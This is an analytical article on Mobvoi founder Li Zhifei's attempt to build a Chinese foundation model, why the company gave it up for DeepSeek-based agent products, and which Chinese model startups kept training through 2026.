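# Li Zhifei on China's "hundred-model war" and the strategy of large-model startups

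## Li Zhifei, Mobvoi and the rush to build Chinese models, 2020 to spring 2023

The hundred-model war (百模大战) is the Chinese media's name for the rush by companies to release large models from early 2023. In Chinese usage, a large model (大模型) is a large language model like the one behind ChatGPT, or a similar model trained on very large amounts of data. Li Zhifei (李志飞), a former Google research scientist who runs the Beijing company Mobvoi (出门问问), joined the rush early. Unlike many founders who entered in 2023, he already had a ten-year-old business, products on sale and an earlier language model. In February 2023 he said that he would build a Chinese OpenAI, and in April his company released a large language model, Sequence Monkey (序列猴子). Mobvoi listed its shares in Hong Kong on 24 April 2024 and later stopped work on the model. In June 2025 Li said that the company could not afford large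 models.

### Li and his company

Li earned a doctorate in computer science at Johns Hopkins University and joined Google in May 2010, according to Qu's May 2023 profile in the South China Morning Post, *How a former Google scientist is trying to ride the wave*. His field was machine translation. He left Google to found Mobvoi in 2012.

Mobvoi began with voice search, and the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing dates its first voice assistant to 2013. ChinAI's *The Long Road to Speech AI (part 2)*, drawing on a Chinese article about Johns Hopkins graduates, recounts that Li fitted the technology to the messaging service WeChat and then, in 2014, to Google Glass. The TicWatch, a smartwatch with the assistant built in, followed in 2015, and by then the company had more than 230 people. Pandaily's *AI Company Mobvoi to Go Public in Hong Kong* reported in April 2023 that Li described three turning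 points in the business: hardware in 2015, software subscriptions around 2019, and generative AI in 2020.

That list omits Mobvoi's car business, which by 2022 brought in more money than any other. In March 2017 Volkswagen bought shares in Mobvoi for US$140 million, and the two companies agreed to set up a joint venture for AI inside vehicles. Volkswagen put in another US$15 million in 2019. At the end of 2021 Mobvoi agreed to sell its part of the venture to Volkswagen for US$15 million and to buy back all of Volkswagen's shares for US$17 million, about a ninth of what Volkswagen had paid in. Mobvoi still had a contract to supply intellectual property to a customer named in the prospectus only as "Automotive Sub A". KrASIA's *Sequence Monkey* identifies the customer as Volkswagen. The contract brought in RMB 213 million in 2022, or 42.6% of Mobvoi's revenue (KrASIA prints RMB 2.13 billion,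 ten times too much). It ended in June 2023, so Li was committing himself to large models in the months when his biggest contract was running out.

Watches and other devices brought in a further RMB 197 million in 2022. The generative AI tools, which a large model was supposed to improve, still earned little. The Standard's *ChatGPT rival keeps IPO flame burning* puts their revenue at US$5.7 million for the year, which made Mobvoi the largest seller of such tools in China, with 9% of the market.

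### What a foundation model is and what it costs

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which developers can build many products. Its size is usually given in parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The South China Morning Post's *Venture capitalist Lee Kai-fu launches AI start-up to seize on 'historical opportunity'* explains that more parameters generally make a model more sophisticated.

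The first and most expensive stage of building a large model is pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Gao (郜, 2023), in *"百模大战"抢滩智慧未来*, an article in a Shanghai newspaper, contrasts this with the older method, in which engineers labelled data by hand for each task, at great expense, and a model for one task was useless for another. A large model learns from unlabelled material on the internet. A little further training, called fine-tuning, then fits it to a particular job at a small part of the cost.

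Pre-training requires large numbers of specialised chips, and engineers who can keep them working together. In June 2023 Zhang Xin, a co-founder of a computing-power supplier, estimated that training a model like GPT-3 on a cluster of a thousand chips took a month and cost more than US$12 million. Zhang gave the figure to Lin (林, 2023), in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*, and added that prices for training chips had risen by over 25% in half a year. According to Finet, a Hong Kong financial site, Mobvoi had 265 research staff in 2022 and research spending of just over RMB 100 million. At about seven yuan to the dollar, one such training run would have used more than four-fifths of that budget, and a developer usually needs more than one run to get a model right.

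A company can sell AI products without paying to train a foundation model. *MaaS渐成共识 科技公司竞逐AI大模型* (杨, 2023), published during the launches of that April, reports that Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, divides the industry into chips, software frameworks, models and applications. Applications are the products that users pay for, such as a writing assistant or a dubbing tool, and they can run on the seller's own model or another firm's. If the other firm's model is closed, the seller can reach it only through the owner's service, usually for a fee, and depends on the owner's prices and permission. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and run its trained parameters, so the seller pays for the computers but not for the pre-training, and can fine-tune the model to suit the product. An application company that trains its own foundation model gets full control but takes on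 the largest cost in the industry. Li Zhifei chose to do this at Mobvoi, which was an application company.

### UCLAI and the search for city money

The choice goes back to 2020. That May, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could write passable text on almost any subject. Few engineers in China had expected much from size alone, and GPT-3 caused a strong reaction. A former Huawei engineer recalls in 01.me's *My Early Encounters with AI* (2024) that the fashionable language model was still BERT, a much smaller design from Google, and that most people reasoned from image recognition, where enlarging a network stopped helping after a certain point.

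In 2020 Mobvoi developed a model called UCLAI, short for "universal Chinese Language AI", which KrASIA presents as a response to GPT-3 and to the prospect of selling AI-generated content. UCLAI could understand and generate text, but its commercial use was narrow. Only the company's writing assistant, Mozhuan Writing, used it, and that did not appear until 2022. Mobvoi's dubbing tool, Moyin Workshop, which opened in 2020, ran on separate models for synthesising and recognising speech. Its tool for making videos with digital presenters also had its own models for speech, faces and vision. In September 2020 Mobvoi also bought two training businesses with shares, one teaching children to code and the other teaching English. It gave up control of both in early 2022.

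According to ChinAI, Li sought public funding for the work from committees in different cities in 2020 and again in 2021, but received it only in October 2022, one month before ChatGPT's release. ChinAI's summary does not name the cities or give the sum. To Li's credit, he was asking for money for large language models more than two years before they became a national cause.

It is less clear how much work Mobvoi did on large models between 2020 and 2023. Longport's *"AIGC First Stock" failed to shine on debut*, an item on an investors' news feed and so a weak source, reports that Mobvoi stopped investing in them after UCLAI because the model was hard to sell. Mobvoi's own list of milestones contains nothing about the model itself between those years, which is consistent with a halt but does not prove one. If Mobvoi did stop, Li's early start gave him a smaller lead than the dates suggest.

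### The announcement of February 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The following May, Li told Qu that he used to linger in bed after waking at eight but now got up and started work at once. He said he had been "quite hard-working in the past five months", a period that began around December.

In February 2023 Li announced that he intended to create a Chinese version of OpenAI. TechNode mentioned the announcement two months later without giving his reasons, and he does not state them in any known interview.

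Others with the same plan did give reasons. Huang Minlie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, argued that OpenAI's best model was closed and that China could not easily use it through a programming interface alone. "It's already a bottleneck, so why aren't we doing it?" Huang asked in an interview published in translation in ChinaTalk's *ChatGPT*. Lee Kai-fu, the venture capitalist and former head of Google China, thought that China could gain a competitive edge in AI only by developing its own models. It is not known whether Li shared either view in February.

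Wang Huiwen, a billionaire co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, shared Li's ambition and even his wording. Lu and Liu (2023) reported on 13 February, in *Meituan Co-Founder Comes Out of Retirement to Set Up China's OpenAI*, that Wang had come out of retirement to build a Chinese OpenAI. His new company received an investment of US$50 million (about RMB 350 million), equal to about 70% of Mobvoi's 2022 revenue.

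Li told Lin that Mobvoi needed no outside financing for its research, because none of its businesses except large models burned much money. Large models, he said, "may be the last thing I do all in". His confidence about funding fits poorly with the Volkswagen contract, which was due to end within weeks, and with the company's application on 30 May to sell shares in Hong Kong.

### Sequence Monkey

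Mobvoi launched Sequence Monkey on 20 April 2023. Li said it had tens of billions of parameters, which TechNode compared with the 175 billion in GPT-3, a model then nearly three years old. KrASIA credits Sequence Monkey with abilities in knowledge, dialogue, mathematics, logic, reasoning and planning, but cites no test results. The general public could not use the model until November.

Mobvoi also presented four creation tools that day. Mozhuan Writing drafts text, Yan Zhi Hua draws pictures from a description, Moyin Workshop reads scripts aloud in a choice of thousands of voice styles, and Weta365 produces videos and livestreams with digital presenters. Three of the four were already on the market, since Mobvoi dates Moyin Workshop to 2020 and the writing and presenter tools to 2022. The launch changed the model underlying these three. Mobvoi argued that maintaining a separate model for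 each kind of content was expensive, and that one poor model in a chain spoiled the work of those after it. A single model handling text, sound and images would reduce both problems. This argument supports having one good model under all the tools, but it does not show that Mobvoi had to train that model itself.

Mobvoi was competing with firms that owned cloud services and had hundreds of millions of users. Baidu had already released its Ernie Bot on 16 March, and Alibaba had opened Tongyi Qianwen to invited testers on 7 April. On 10 April SenseTime, a company known for image recognition, presented a set of models that included a Chinese language model of 180 billion parameters, according to Yang. The speech-recognition company iFlytek followed on 6 May. Sequence Monkey was several times smaller than SenseTime's model, but parameter counts are a rough guide to quality, and the engineer Wu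 Hequan told Gao that speed, cost, energy use and convenience should count too.

### The phrase and the counts

By then the rush was known as the "hundred-model war". One of the earliest uses of the phrase in print dates from March 2023, when an unnamed Chinese entrepreneur told the podcast OneMoreAI that China needed a big model of its own and that a few strong ones would survive the competition. Colville, in *Hundred Model War*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of political terms, traces the phrase to this period and says it echoes the Hundred Regiments Offensive (百团大战), a Communist campaign against Japanese forces in 1940. Gao compares it with the "thousand-group war" (千团大战) among group-buying websites in the early years of the mobile internet. State media adopted the phrase enthusiastically, and a state broadcaster listed it among the ten buzzwords of 2023.

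The "hundred" in "hundred-model war" was at first a figure of speech. The usual count for 2023 is 79, from a Chinese survey, the *China Large AI Model Map Research Report*, which covers models with more than one billion parameters released in China by 28 May. The glossary of Mobvoi's listing document uses the same threshold, which is low enough that a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3 could qualify. Universities and research institutes were also releasing models, so 79 is not the number of companies. Only a partial figure exists for the years before the rush. *Trends in China's LLMs* examined 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, selected for their size and the computing power behind them.

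Counts for 2024 are higher and less precise. In January the head of the chatbot company Xiaoice used a round figure of more than 100 large models when he predicted, in TMTPost's *Exclusive Interview With Xiaoice CEO Li Di*, that they would soon be indistinguishable. Colville put the total at over 300 language models in mid-2024, without setting a minimum size. Government statisticians had reported in March that only about 100 of China's models were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT.

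## Giving up model training and relying on other firms' models, 2024 to 2026

In the last week of June 2025, fourteen months after Mobvoi listed its shares, Li said publicly that the company was no longer trying to build a foundation model. *AIGC Firm Mobvoi Unveils AI Hardware TicNote* (Zhang, 2025) quotes him as saying that large models "are not something we can afford to play with" and that only a few global companies could survive in the field. Li partly blamed the Chinese market. He said that in the United States, a founder whose model pleased customers would make money or find a buyer, but in China "that's not how the game is played".

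The occasion was the Beijing launch of TicNote, a voice recorder 3 mm thick that attaches magnetically to the back of a phone. It records for more than 20 hours, transcribes speech and turns the transcript into summaries and mind maps. Mobvoi priced the two Chinese versions at RMB 999 and RMB 1,499, and had launched an international version at US$159.99 in April. Li called the device "a carrier for our Agent software". An agent is a program that uses a large model to plan a task and carry out the steps. He said the device's value did not depend on shipping hundreds of thousands of units. Around the time of the launch, he spoke of a renewed belief in artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work), which he now expected to reach through agents.

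### What a foundation model would have cost

Mobvoi's accounts support Li's argument about money. In July 2025 Yin Qi, a co-founder of the image-recognition company Megvii, estimated that a foundation-model company spends RMB 2–3 billion a year on computing. Mobvoi's *Annual Report 2024* gives its revenue for that year as RMB 390.3 million, including RMB 221.7 million from AIGC ("AI-generated content"), its name for generative AI products such as its writing and dubbing tools. Yin's estimate is five to eight times Mobvoi's total revenue, nine to fourteen times its AIGC revenue, and fifteen to twenty-two times the RMB 136.9 million it spent on research and development in 2024.

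The listing did little to change this. Mobvoi's *Interim Report 2024* (2024) puts the company's cash at RMB 385.9 million at the end of June 2024, two months after it sold the shares. That would have paid Yin's bill for seven to ten weeks. By the time TicNote launched, Mobvoi's market value was about HK$530 million, roughly a quarter of the lower end of Yin's range.

Yin's figure is one executive's estimate for a company that keeps training new models. A single model of modest size costs far less. Mobvoi spent RMB 154.7 million on all its research in 2023, the year it launched Sequence Monkey. It could therefore afford a model with tens of billions of parameters, but not a replacement every few months, which its larger rivals were producing.

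### When work on Sequence Monkey stopped

Accounts differ on when Mobvoi gave up the model. Zhang reports that Li admitted shelving its development two months after launch because of research costs and pressure from global giants. Taken literally, this means the work ended in June 2023, the same month as the Volkswagen contract. An unnamed employee told the Chinese business site 36Kr that it ended in early 2024, about when the company listed. The two accounts would agree if "launch" meant the model's opening to the general public in November 2023, which would put the end of the work in January 2024. This is only a guess, because Zhang paraphrases Li rather than quoting him.

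Mobvoi, however, told its shareholders that it had its own large model. It had described itself that way when it sold its shares in April 2024, and it did so again in its first report after the listing. In that report, Mobvoi credits the growth of its product range in the first half of 2024 to continuous iteration of its "core large model", and a diagram shows Sequence Monkey underneath all the AIGC tools. In June 2024, as OpenAI prepared to block developers in China from its programming interface, Mobvoi invited them to move to Sequence Monkey. Moomoo's *出门问问为OpenAI API用户推出一键搬家计划*, a news item on a share-trading platform, describes an interface fully compatible with OpenAI's and a subsidy of 200 million tokens, the word fragments that model sellers use to measure usage.

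A company can keep selling a model after it stops training it, and "iteration" can mean fine-tuning as well as a new round of pre-training. The annual report for 2024, published after both supposed end dates for the work, still calls Sequence Monkey self-developed and lists new achievements under its name: an open dataset, certification on Huawei's processors, and a model for understanding video. But to explain why research spending fell, Mobvoi cites "significant" initial investments in UCLAI and Sequence Monkey in previous years and says the technology it had accumulated allowed it to keep operating at the same level with fewer people. This suggests that Mobvoi was maintaining its existing technology rather than preparing its next foundation model.

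Mobvoi's research spending through the first half of 2024 fits the employee's date better than June 2023. The company spent RMB 72.6 million in the first half of 2023 and, subtracting that from the annual figure, RMB 82.1 million in the second. It would more likely have spent less in the second half if it had dropped its most expensive project in June. Spending then fell to RMB 55.8 million in the first half of 2024, which Mobvoi attributes to lower pay and fewer staff, before rising to RMB 81.1 million in the second half. Redundancy payments may explain some of the rise. Mobvoi spent RMB 20.1 million on them in 2024, though it does not say how much went to researchers, and its workforce shrank from more than 300 in June 2024 to about 222 in December.

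Early 2024 is therefore the more likely date, but the evidence for it is one anonymous employee's account and an uneven set of figures. Mobvoi gave up training foundation models but continued to train specialised ones. In 2024 it released four generations of a model for drawing anime pictures, and by early 2025 its speech model, TicVoice, had reached its seventh generation. Such models are much cheaper to train than a general language model, and speech was the field in which Mobvoi had the longest experience.

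### The price war of May 2024

If the employee's date is right, Mobvoi stopped training models shortly before the price of using them fell sharply. At the beginning of May 2024, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek priced its new V2 model at RMB 1 per million tokens of input. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, followed on 15 May with RMB 0.8 for its main Doubao model. On 21 May, Alibaba cut the input price of Qwen-Long, a model for long documents, from RMB 20 per million tokens to RMB 0.5, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free.

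The price cuts removed most of the income that a company selling access to a model earned from each customer. At RMB 0.5 per million tokens, a seller would have to process about 11 trillion input tokens a day to earn RMB 2 billion a year, the lower end of Yin's computing bill. Alibaba and ByteDance could sustain such prices with income from other businesses, and Alibaba also hoped to sell cloud services to the same customers. Mobvoi had no comparable income, and a small seller now had little to offer customers. The 200 million tokens in Mobvoi's June offer, counted as input, were worth RMB 4,000 at Alibaba's old price and RMB 100 at the new one.

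The same price cuts benefited application makers. For a writing tool that sent a billion tokens a month to Qwen-Long, the monthly input bill would have fallen from RMB 20,000 to RMB 500. The price war therefore strengthened the financial case for renting a model rather than owning one.

Mobvoi was both a seller and a buyer in this market. Revenue from its AI enterprise business, which sold to companies, fell from RMB 10.7 million in the first half of 2024 to RMB 5.7 million in the second, while AIGC revenue rose from RMB 92.3 million to RMB 129.4 million. These are the changes one would expect from the price war, but it may not have caused them. Mobvoi says it chose to stop taking made-to-order projects for large clients, and credits the AIGC growth to more paying users and new products.

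### Building on DeepSeek and other outside models

Mobvoi replaced its own foundation model with models it made by fine-tuning and distilling open-weight ones. In distillation, engineers train a smaller model on a strong model's answers to many questions. The smaller model is cheaper to run and has much of the strong model's ability on the tasks the questions covered.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before answering and whose licence allows distillation. Mobvoi adopted it in February through Huawei's cloud service, which runs on Huawei's own Ascend processors. Mobvoi could use one of the best models in the world within weeks of its release, without pre-training a model or finding the advanced American chips whose sale to China US export controls had restricted since October 2022. Shadow AI, the agent software in TicNote, runs on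 models such as DeepSeek-R1, and the version of TicNote sold abroad also uses GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI.

Mobvoi's use of both DeepSeek's R1, an open model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed one, suggests a practical attitude to openness. In his chairman's statement for 2024, Li names DeepSeek as a model to build on but does not discuss whether models should be open. The difference still matters to Mobvoi, because it depends on OpenAI's prices and permission for GPT-4o but not on DeepSeek's for R1.

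The savings are large. Mobvoi's *Annual Report 2025* reports a gross margin of 86.7% for its software business on revenue of RMB 148.8 million, which leaves about RMB 20 million for all the direct costs of providing the software. If Mobvoi includes its payments for outside models in those costs, as software companies usually do, the payments were at most 1% of the lower end of Yin's range.

The drawback of this approach is that every competitor can download the same model. Mobvoi had itself argued in its 2024 interim report that a company needed both its own model and the ability to keep up with the newest ones, or the next generation of large models could wipe out its products. Mobvoi compared its products to a lighthouse that guides research, and its model to a ship's engine. Li's chairman's statement for 2024, written after R1 had appeared, is more hopeful about other companies' progress.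 In it, he calls Mobvoi a "product company with model iteration capability" and argues that better models would lift such a company as rising water lifts a boat, instead of flooding it.

Over the next eighteen months, improving models hurt Mobvoi more than they helped it. Mobvoi blamed a fall in its 2025 software revenue on stronger competition and on language models improving so fast that some business customers put off buying. By mid-2026 it accepted that the advantages of its older AIGC tools, such as dubbing and digital presenters, had "gradually diminished", much as the 2024 interim report had warned. Keeping Sequence Monkey might not have prevented this, because a company with Mobvoi's budget had little chance of keeping that model level with R1.

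### Results from 2024 to mid-2026

Mobvoi's total revenue fell 23.0% in 2024, from RMB 507.1 million to RMB 390.3 million. Alongside this figure, the company reported growth of 6.0%, which it calculated by excluding the last income from its contract with "Automotive Sub A". That income was RMB 138.8 million, and removing it reduces 2023 revenue to RMB 368.3 million. Excluding a contract that has ended is reasonable when assessing the remaining business, but the payment was not a one-off, since the same contract had brought in RMB 213 million in 2022. The 2023 payment also had a gross margin close to 100%.

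Mobvoi's AIGC revenue grew 88.5% in a year, to RMB 221.7 million. By the end of 2024 the company counted more than 10 million registered users of its AIGC tools and more than a million paying ones. It aimed the tools at small businesses and professional users to avoid taking on custom projects for big companies or competing with the internet giants for ordinary consumers. Spending on sales and marketing rose by RMB 45.3 million to RMB 196.0 million, an increase Mobvoi attributes to promoting AIGC.

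When Mobvoi cut that spending in 2025, its revenue also fell. That year the company began reporting AIGC and enterprise software as one item, so it no longer gives a separate figure for AIGC. Even if all the software revenue in 2025 had come from AIGC, the AIGC business would have shrunk by a third.

The following figures are in millions of RMB. The 2026 figures come from Mobvoi's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

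| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 507.1 | 390.3 | 323.0 | 78.7 |
| AI software | 343.2 | 238.1 | 148.8 | 42.5 |
| Devices | 163.8 | 152.2 | 174.2 | 36.2 |
| Research and development | 154.7 | 136.9 | 77.7 | 27.0 |
| Sales and marketing | 150.7 | 196.0 | 126.6 | 43.0 |
| Loss | 802.6 | 721.5 | 68.9 | 49.6 |

Mobvoi's reported losses for 2023 and 2024 overstate how badly the business did. In 2024, RMB 480.5 million of the loss was a change in the book value of shares that investors had the right to sell back to the company. This change involved no cash payment, and the item disappeared after the listing. In his chairman's statement for 2025, Li highlighted a loss 90.5% smaller than the year before. Excluding the book-value change, listing costs and share-based pay, the loss narrowed by 72.6%, from RMB 210.3 million in 2024 to RMB 57.5 million in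 2025.

That is still a large improvement, but it came early in the year. Mobvoi lost only RMB 2.9 million in the first half of 2025, when it launched TicNote, and about RMB 66 million in the second half. In the first half of 2026, revenue was 56% lower than a year earlier, with software down 47% and devices down 63%. Mobvoi also spent more on sales and marketing than its gross profit of RMB 36.6 million.

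Mobvoi describes the decline as a "proactive choice" to run down old products and make room for new ones. Some evidence supports this, since the company sold old stock below list price, which reduced both revenue and margins. But it also cites factors it did not choose, including fiercer competition, the rising cost of winning customers and slow purchasing by businesses. Its net current assets (money and goods it could turn into cash within a year, minus debts due in that time) fell from RMB 200.7 million to RMB 153.1 million in six months. At that pace, they would last a little over a year and a half.

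### Agents and a smaller company

The TicNote recorder, now one of Mobvoi's two main product lines, has grown into a range of devices. TicNote Pods, earphones with their own 4G connection, appeared on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in December 2025, and a recording watch followed in June 2026. In July Mobvoi released an edition of TicNote for WeCom, Tencent's messaging service for businesses. Li had told Zhang that he chose products like these because the market was too small to interest a phone maker such as Xiaomi. Overseas sales were modest at that time. Mobvoi does not report TicNote's sales separately from those of its other devices, so sales of the new range may have grown even though total device revenue fell in 2026.

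The 2025 annual report describes the other line, CodeBanana, as a cloud service in which agents write software, so that a product manager can make a working prototype without an engineer. Mobvoi officially launched it in April 2026 as a broader workplace platform that combines group chat, files and agents around a shared project. This puts the company in the office software market, which is much less sheltered than the one Li described for TicNote, because Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all have products there that millions of people already use.

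Li presents Mobvoi as the first test of such tools. "A single engineer can now build an entire product," he said in June 2025. In his statement for 2025, he calls for a flat organisation of "full-stack" employees, who take a product from idea to delivery with agents doing much of the work, and reports that revenue per employee rose by 22.5% that year. But Mobvoi had about 138 employees in June 2026, and doubling its half-year revenue gives RMB 1.14 million per employee, about a third less than in 2024. Agents may well have allowed Mobvoi to develop products with fewer people, but it has not yet gained enough customers to replace the ones it lost.

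## Which Chinese model companies survived, and what that says about Li's verdict

In June 2025 Li said that only a few global companies could survive in foundation models. He may have meant that only giants can pay for pre-training. By December 2026 that had turned out to be wrong, unless a "giant" is any company that can raise billions of dollars. He may instead have meant that a company with Mobvoi's income could not compete, and that had held up well. A third possible meaning, that many firms can train a model but only a few can keep one close to the best in the world, is harder to judge. Several Chinese startups were still training large models, and their best was about three months behind the leading closed model, but new American restrictions had just made it harder for the startups to keep up.

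### 01.AI gives up its largest models

Lee Kai-fu, who argued in 2023 that China had to develop its own models, reached a view like Li's six months before him. In mid-December 2024 his startup, 01.AI, told its pre-training and infrastructure teams that they would be moving. By the end of the month Alibaba's model division had offered jobs to members of the pre-training team, and Alibaba Cloud had taken in the infrastructure team. On 6 January 2025 a rumour spread online that 01.AI had sold both teams. Lee denied it that evening. In an interview the next day, translated in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, he said the staff had joined a laboratory that 01.AI was setting up with Alibaba, one of its main investors. 01.AI would now leave the training of very large models to Alibaba.

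Lee's main reason was cost. "It's clear that only tech giants can afford to pursue this path," he said, and he thought a startup that kept buying computing power for ever-larger models would not survive. He was less consistent about whether larger models were still worth having. He cited the view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that scaling might have reached its limits, but later in the interview he said that doubts about scaling had not driven the decision. Chips were only an indirect factor. 01.AI owned none and trained on rented machines, and Lee mentioned technology restrictions as a reason for somebody in China to keep training very large models. Alibaba's large models could then act as "teacher models", whose abilities 01.AI would distil into smaller ones.

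01.AI therefore kept pre-training models, but none larger than Yi-Lightning, its 2024 model, and looked for customers who would pay for models of that size. Its 2024 revenue was above RMB 100 million, compared with Mobvoi's RMB 390 million. Between 20% and 30% came from consumer products sold abroad, such as the productivity tool PopAi, and most of the rest from business customers in gaming, finance and energy. Lee said that without a profitable application, "you're essentially running a tech lab". He planned to turn some of 01.AI's business lines into separate companies with their own investors.

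In March 2025 01.AI launched Wanzhi (万智), a platform that connects DeepSeek's models to a company's databases and lets the company fine-tune them and build agents. Lee compared DeepSeek to the kernel of Windows and his own product to the rest of the operating system. He made his best-known forecast while promoting Wanzhi, in an interview with Bloomberg on 20 March. In his published transcript, *彭博社对话李开复* (2025), he guessed that three Chinese model builders would remain: DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. He allowed for a fourth, and the Chinese version of the transcript adds a possible fifth. He argued that in most markets the winner makes a great deal of money, the runner-up breaks even and everyone else fails. He thought models were an extreme case because it is hard to make money from the model itself. He included ByteDance because it could spread the cost over more customers than anyone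 else. He also said that investors in both China and the United States had lost interest and that "nobody wants to fund pioneer models."

Lee had a commercial interest in this forecast, because Wanzhi was easier to sell if customers believed that the contest between foundation models was nearly over and that the value now lay in the software around them. Li had a similar interest when he gave his verdict at the TicNote launch three months later.

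### The startups that kept training

Lee's claim about investors was the first part of the forecast to fail. *千亿估值之上 “大模型五强”直面商业大考* (周, 2026), a May 2026 article in China's Securities Times, described DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun as the "big five" of Chinese model companies. All five began as startups, and only DeepSeek was on Lee's list.

DeepSeek depended least on outside investors. Its parent, the quantitative investment firm High-Flyer (幻方量化), paid for its research, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, refused to meet investors. According to someone close to him, he thought venture capital would distort the company's decisions. In April 2026 news leaked that DeepSeek was planning its first outside round. Within a month the round's reported size grew from US$300 million to as much as RMB 50 billion. Liang would contribute up to RMB 20 billion of that and keep control of about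 84% of the shares. Zhou explains that DeepSeek wanted the round less for the cash than to set a market price for its employees' share options. The reported terms valued the company at over RMB 350 billion (about US$51.5 billion), although it had hardly begun to sell anything. By September its valuation was about US$74 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

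DeepSeek is the clearest exception to the rule that only giants can pay for large models. It is an unusual case because its founder already owned a successful investment firm, which few founders of AI companies do. Lee guessed that DeepSeek's operating costs were about 2% of OpenAI's, which he put at US$7 billion for 2024. That would be US$140 million, or roughly RMB 1 billion, which is half the lower end of Yin's estimate for computing but two and a half times Mobvoi's 2024 revenue.

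Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, relies on investors. Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023. In December 2025 it closed a US$500 million round, and Yang told employees that the company held more than RMB 10 billion in cash and would use the new money to buy chips "more aggressively" and train its next model, K3. *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍* (Li Yutong 李宇彤, 2026) reports that Moonshot raised a further US$700 million in February and US$2 billion in May. It raised another US$3.5 billion in July, according to Bloomberg's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). The July round valued Moonshot at US$35 billion (the headline is in Singapore dollars), eight times its value at the end of 2025.

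Together, these rounds raised about US$6.7 billion in eight months, more than a hundred times Mobvoi's 2024 revenue. Moonshot's investors include Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and China Mobile, so giants pay for some of its pre-training even though they do not carry it out. Yang wrote in December that Moonshot was in no hurry to list, because private investors could supply more money than the stock market. By September the company had filed confidentially to sell shares in Hong Kong. China Money Network reports a target of US$3 billion, while Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, reports US$5 billion.

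Moonshot's sales are growing fast but are small beside these sums. Its annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, rose from US$100 million in early March 2026 to US$300 million in June. After Moonshot released K3 in July, daily sales rose at least sixfold, according to one person familiar with the matter. The company's confidential filing did not reveal its losses. *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) notes that open-weight AI was still losing money while investors competed to put more into it.

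Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, when the exchange had special rules for technology companies that were not yet profitable, and both share prices soared. Zhipu sold its shares at HK$116.2. By May they traded at about HK$900, which made the company worth more than HK$400 billion, about 750 times Mobvoi's value when it launched TicNote. The price has swung widely since. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*, put Zhipu's value at US$80 billion in June, and China Money Network put it at US$66 billion in September. StepFun, the last of the five, was about to complete a private round of nearly US$2.5 billion in May and had dismantled its offshore holding structure to prepare for a Hong Kong listing.

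In 2025 Zhipu had revenue of RMB 724 million, a loss of RMB 4.70 billion and research spending of RMB 3.18 billion. Its revenue was a little over twice Mobvoi's that year, but it spent 41 times as much on research. What customers paid for Zhipu's models did not cover the cost of making them, so shareholders paid the difference. Two months after its own listing, Mobvoi held RMB 385.9 million in cash, about an eighth of what Zhipu spent on research in 2025.

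This supports Li's view that Mobvoi could not afford to continue, but it weakens his explanation that the Chinese market does not reward founders with popular models. Within a year, investors were competing for shares in such founders' companies. Initial size was not decisive either, since Moonshot did not exist when Li announced his plan in February 2023, while Mobvoi was already an established business. The survivors had models good enough to attract capital, which then paid for better models. Mobvoi had dropped out before investors put in the large sums.

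Survival to December 2026 is also not the same as success. Zhou compares the five with the "four dragons" of Chinese image recognition, SenseTime, CloudWalk, Megvii and Yitu, which excited investors just as much a decade earlier. Megvii and Yitu failed to list. SenseTime listed but lost RMB 35.7 billion from 2021 to 2025, and CloudWalk lost money in each of those years. Model companies have a better product to sell, because they can charge for standard subscriptions and usage instead of building a custom system for every client. But they also spend more, and a rival's new model can make theirs obsolete in months. If investors lose patience before sales catch up, Lee's prediction of three survivors could still come true.

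### New entrants

Some companies left, but others entered after Lee had predicted consolidation. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first open-weight language model, the seven-billion-parameter MiMo, in April 2025, and followed it in December with one of 309 billion. Meituan released LongCat-Flash, with 560 billion parameters, in September 2025. At least nine Chinese companies now train large general models: these two, the five startups, Alibaba and ByteDance.

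Nine is far fewer than the number of developers behind the 79 models of May 2023. Many dropped out or stopped competing, so Li was right about the general direction, but the number of serious competitors did not fall to three. Xiaomi and Meituan are very large companies whose profitable businesses can pay for research, so they fit the claim about giants better than Moonshot or Zhipu does. Meituan trains its own model and has also invested in Moonshot as a hedge.

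### Open weights and the gap to the best closed models

Many of these companies let anyone download their models, even though the models cost billions to make. One advantage is that a company short of chips can reach more users than it could serve itself. In the summer of 2026, demand for Moonshot's K3 was so high that the company ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers, as Shen (2026) reported on 20 July in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. A week later Moonshot released the weights, so that customers could run K3 on other people's machines. By September it was discussing agreements under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would host Kimi and share the revenue.

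Open weights also help a company that starts behind. Customers have little reason to switch to a closed model that is slightly worse than OpenAI's, but they may still want a slightly worse model if they can download, modify and run it cheaply. DeepSeek became famous across China this way. According to Lee, chief executives came back from the New Year holiday in 2025 demanding that their companies use it. But developers have trouble charging for a model that others can also host, and attention goes to very few models. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantial sellers of closed models and describes a much more crowded open market in which adoption is "brutally concentrated".

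Application companies get most of the benefit. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla considers either kind good enough for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Many of the jobs Mobvoi's products do, such as summarising a meeting, are well within that limit.

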